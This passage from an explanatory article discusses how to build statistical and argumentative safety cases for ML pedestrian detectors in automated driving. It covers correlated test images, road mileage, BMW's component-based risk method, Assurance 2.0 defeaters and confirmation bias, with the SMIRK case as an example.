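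Statisticians can estimate how much information related images contain. If each scenario has m images, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a scenario, the number of independent images to which they are equivalent is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

SMIRK has about 110 pedestrian images per scenario. With ρ = 0.5, the 202,712 images are worth about 3,650 independent ones.

Even the scenarios are not fully independent, because they show only three people. For a claim about how well the detector works on different people, the number of trials is closer to three. Three successes in three trials give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate, and that assumes the three people were chosen at random.

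Hawkins and colleagues suggest designs that follow the majority result over several images. Dependence between errors also weakens these designs, because the same mistake can appear in most of the images.

### Evidence for a new model version

If developers retrain a detector that has passed 30,000 independent encounters, its weights change, so those successes no longer give a bound on the new version's failure rate. They still provide some reassurance about the data, the development process and the rest of the car. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

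The manufacturer can get new evidence most easily by running the new version on recordings of the old encounters. But if the developers study each failure and retrain until the new version passes, the recordings become part of the development data. The manufacturer can avoid this by withholding some recordings from the developers, as AMLAS requires for verification data, and replacing them regularly. Tests on recordings are also offline tests, so the manufacturer still needs some closed-loop testing.

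### What mileage adds

Driving the finished car on real roads tests all its parts together, but showing that the car is safe this way takes a great many miles. If the target is at most one fatal crash in 100 million miles, the 3/n rule requires 300 million miles without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need almost 14 years to cover that distance, and the software would change many times in that time.

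A manufacturer that builds the system first and then tries to prove its safety only by test driving would need a large fleet and many years, a problem Werling and colleagues call the "Approval Trap". Test driving can demonstrate less demanding targets. Showing that a lane-keeping system fails less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, which ten cars running day and night could drive in under two weeks.

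Road testing can reveal unexpected hazards and show whether the assumptions in the safety case are realistic, even when the distance driven is too short to prove a low crash rate. For example, if the safety case assumes that the camera and lidar rarely fail together, engineers can look for joint failures in the recordings. They can also count milder events, such as late braking, which happen often enough to measure, but they need separate evidence of how well these events predict serious crashes.

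A mileage figure also needs a context. A million miles on motorways provides little evidence about children near a school.

### Calculating the risk from the parts

BMW's engineers measured parts of the system and calculated the overall risk from those measurements, rather than relying on mileage alone. In the framework that Werling and colleagues published in 2025, the team first lists the scenarios in which the car could do harm. It then designs a redundant system, measures how often the parts fail in each scenario, and estimates the remaining risk by simulating many random variations. Finally, it uses a sensitivity analysis to find which uncertainties affect the result most.

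Their example with three pedestrian sensors, which miss none, one and two people in 1,000 encounters, shows how much data this can save. For a sensor with k misses in n encounters, the framework estimates the failure rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The car fails to react if at least two sensors miss the pedestrian:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

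Werling and colleagues calculate that testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, about a hundred times as much data as the method needs.

These are average estimates. A safety assessor may prefer the more cautious 95% bounds, which raise the result to about six failures in 100,000. Showing that by testing the whole car would take about 48,000 stops without a failure, so the reduction in testing is still nearly fiftyfold.

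But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If fog makes two of them fail together in one of every 10,000 encounters, the true failure rate is about ten times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters would contain no such joint failure about 90% of the time. The framework includes an analysis of dependent performance, and a safety case based on this method needs strong evidence about how often sensors fail together. Tests in fog, glare and heavy rain would provide more of that evidence than another thousand encounters in good weather.

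### Assurance 2.0 and the search for counterarguments

Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, deals with the structure of the argument. According to Chen and colleagues, it allows five kinds of reasoning step:

- making an abstract claim more specific;
- replacing a claim with an equivalent or more useful one;
- splitting a claim into parts;
- calculating a result;
- linking a claim to evidence.

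Side claims explain why each step is justified. The method also adds defeaters, which are explicit reasons why a claim might be false. The team must refute each defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The team aims for a conclusion that no credible new information would overturn.

For SMIRK, one claim might be that the complete system misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A defeater could be that the check rejects people dressed differently from those in the training data. To answer it, the team would have to calculate the miss rate for each figure with the check switched on, which would reveal the problem with the construction worker.

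These methods can be combined. AMLAS sets out what evidence a team should collect at each stage of development, and BMW's framework can turn some of that evidence into a risk estimate. In an Assurance 2.0 argument, that estimate would support a calculation step, and "the sensors fail together in fog" would be one of its defeaters.

Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, consider AMLAS too dependent on manual work and too focused on the period before release. They also find that Assurance 2.0 lacks a standard way to make sure an argument covers everything relevant. Their templates divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and cover people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment in each phase. They apply the templates to an end-to-end driving system. Such templates can help a team notice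 a topic it has forgotten, but they can't show that the evidence on it is sound.

### Confirmation bias

Critics object that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that a car is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and interpret doubtful results in its favour. The team also chooses the claims, the tests and often the pass marks.

SMIRK gives some support to this objection, although its developers were unusually open. The test report used a more lenient limit for missed sequences than the written requirement. The analysis by group concentrated on children, where the team already knew why small figures were hard to detect. However, the check was causing more misses of the construction worker at close range. Both could be ordinary oversights, but neither the independent testers nor the pre-publication reviewers corrected them.

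Supporters of Assurance 2.0 reply that defeaters make the search for contrary evidence part of the method. This improves on an argument that contains only supporting claims, but a team can still choose defeaters it knows how to answer. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's remaining limitations.

Independent verification, which AMLAS requires, would be a stronger safeguard if the testers also wrote some of the defeaters and chose which groups to examine. Setting the pass marks before testing and making any later change visible would have exposed the difference between 1% and 3%.

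Publishing the underlying counts lets outsiders repeat the analysis. Readers can calculate the construction worker's miss rate only because the SMIRK team published its results by group, with and without the check. A manufacturer may not want to publish such figures, but it can give them to the approval authority.
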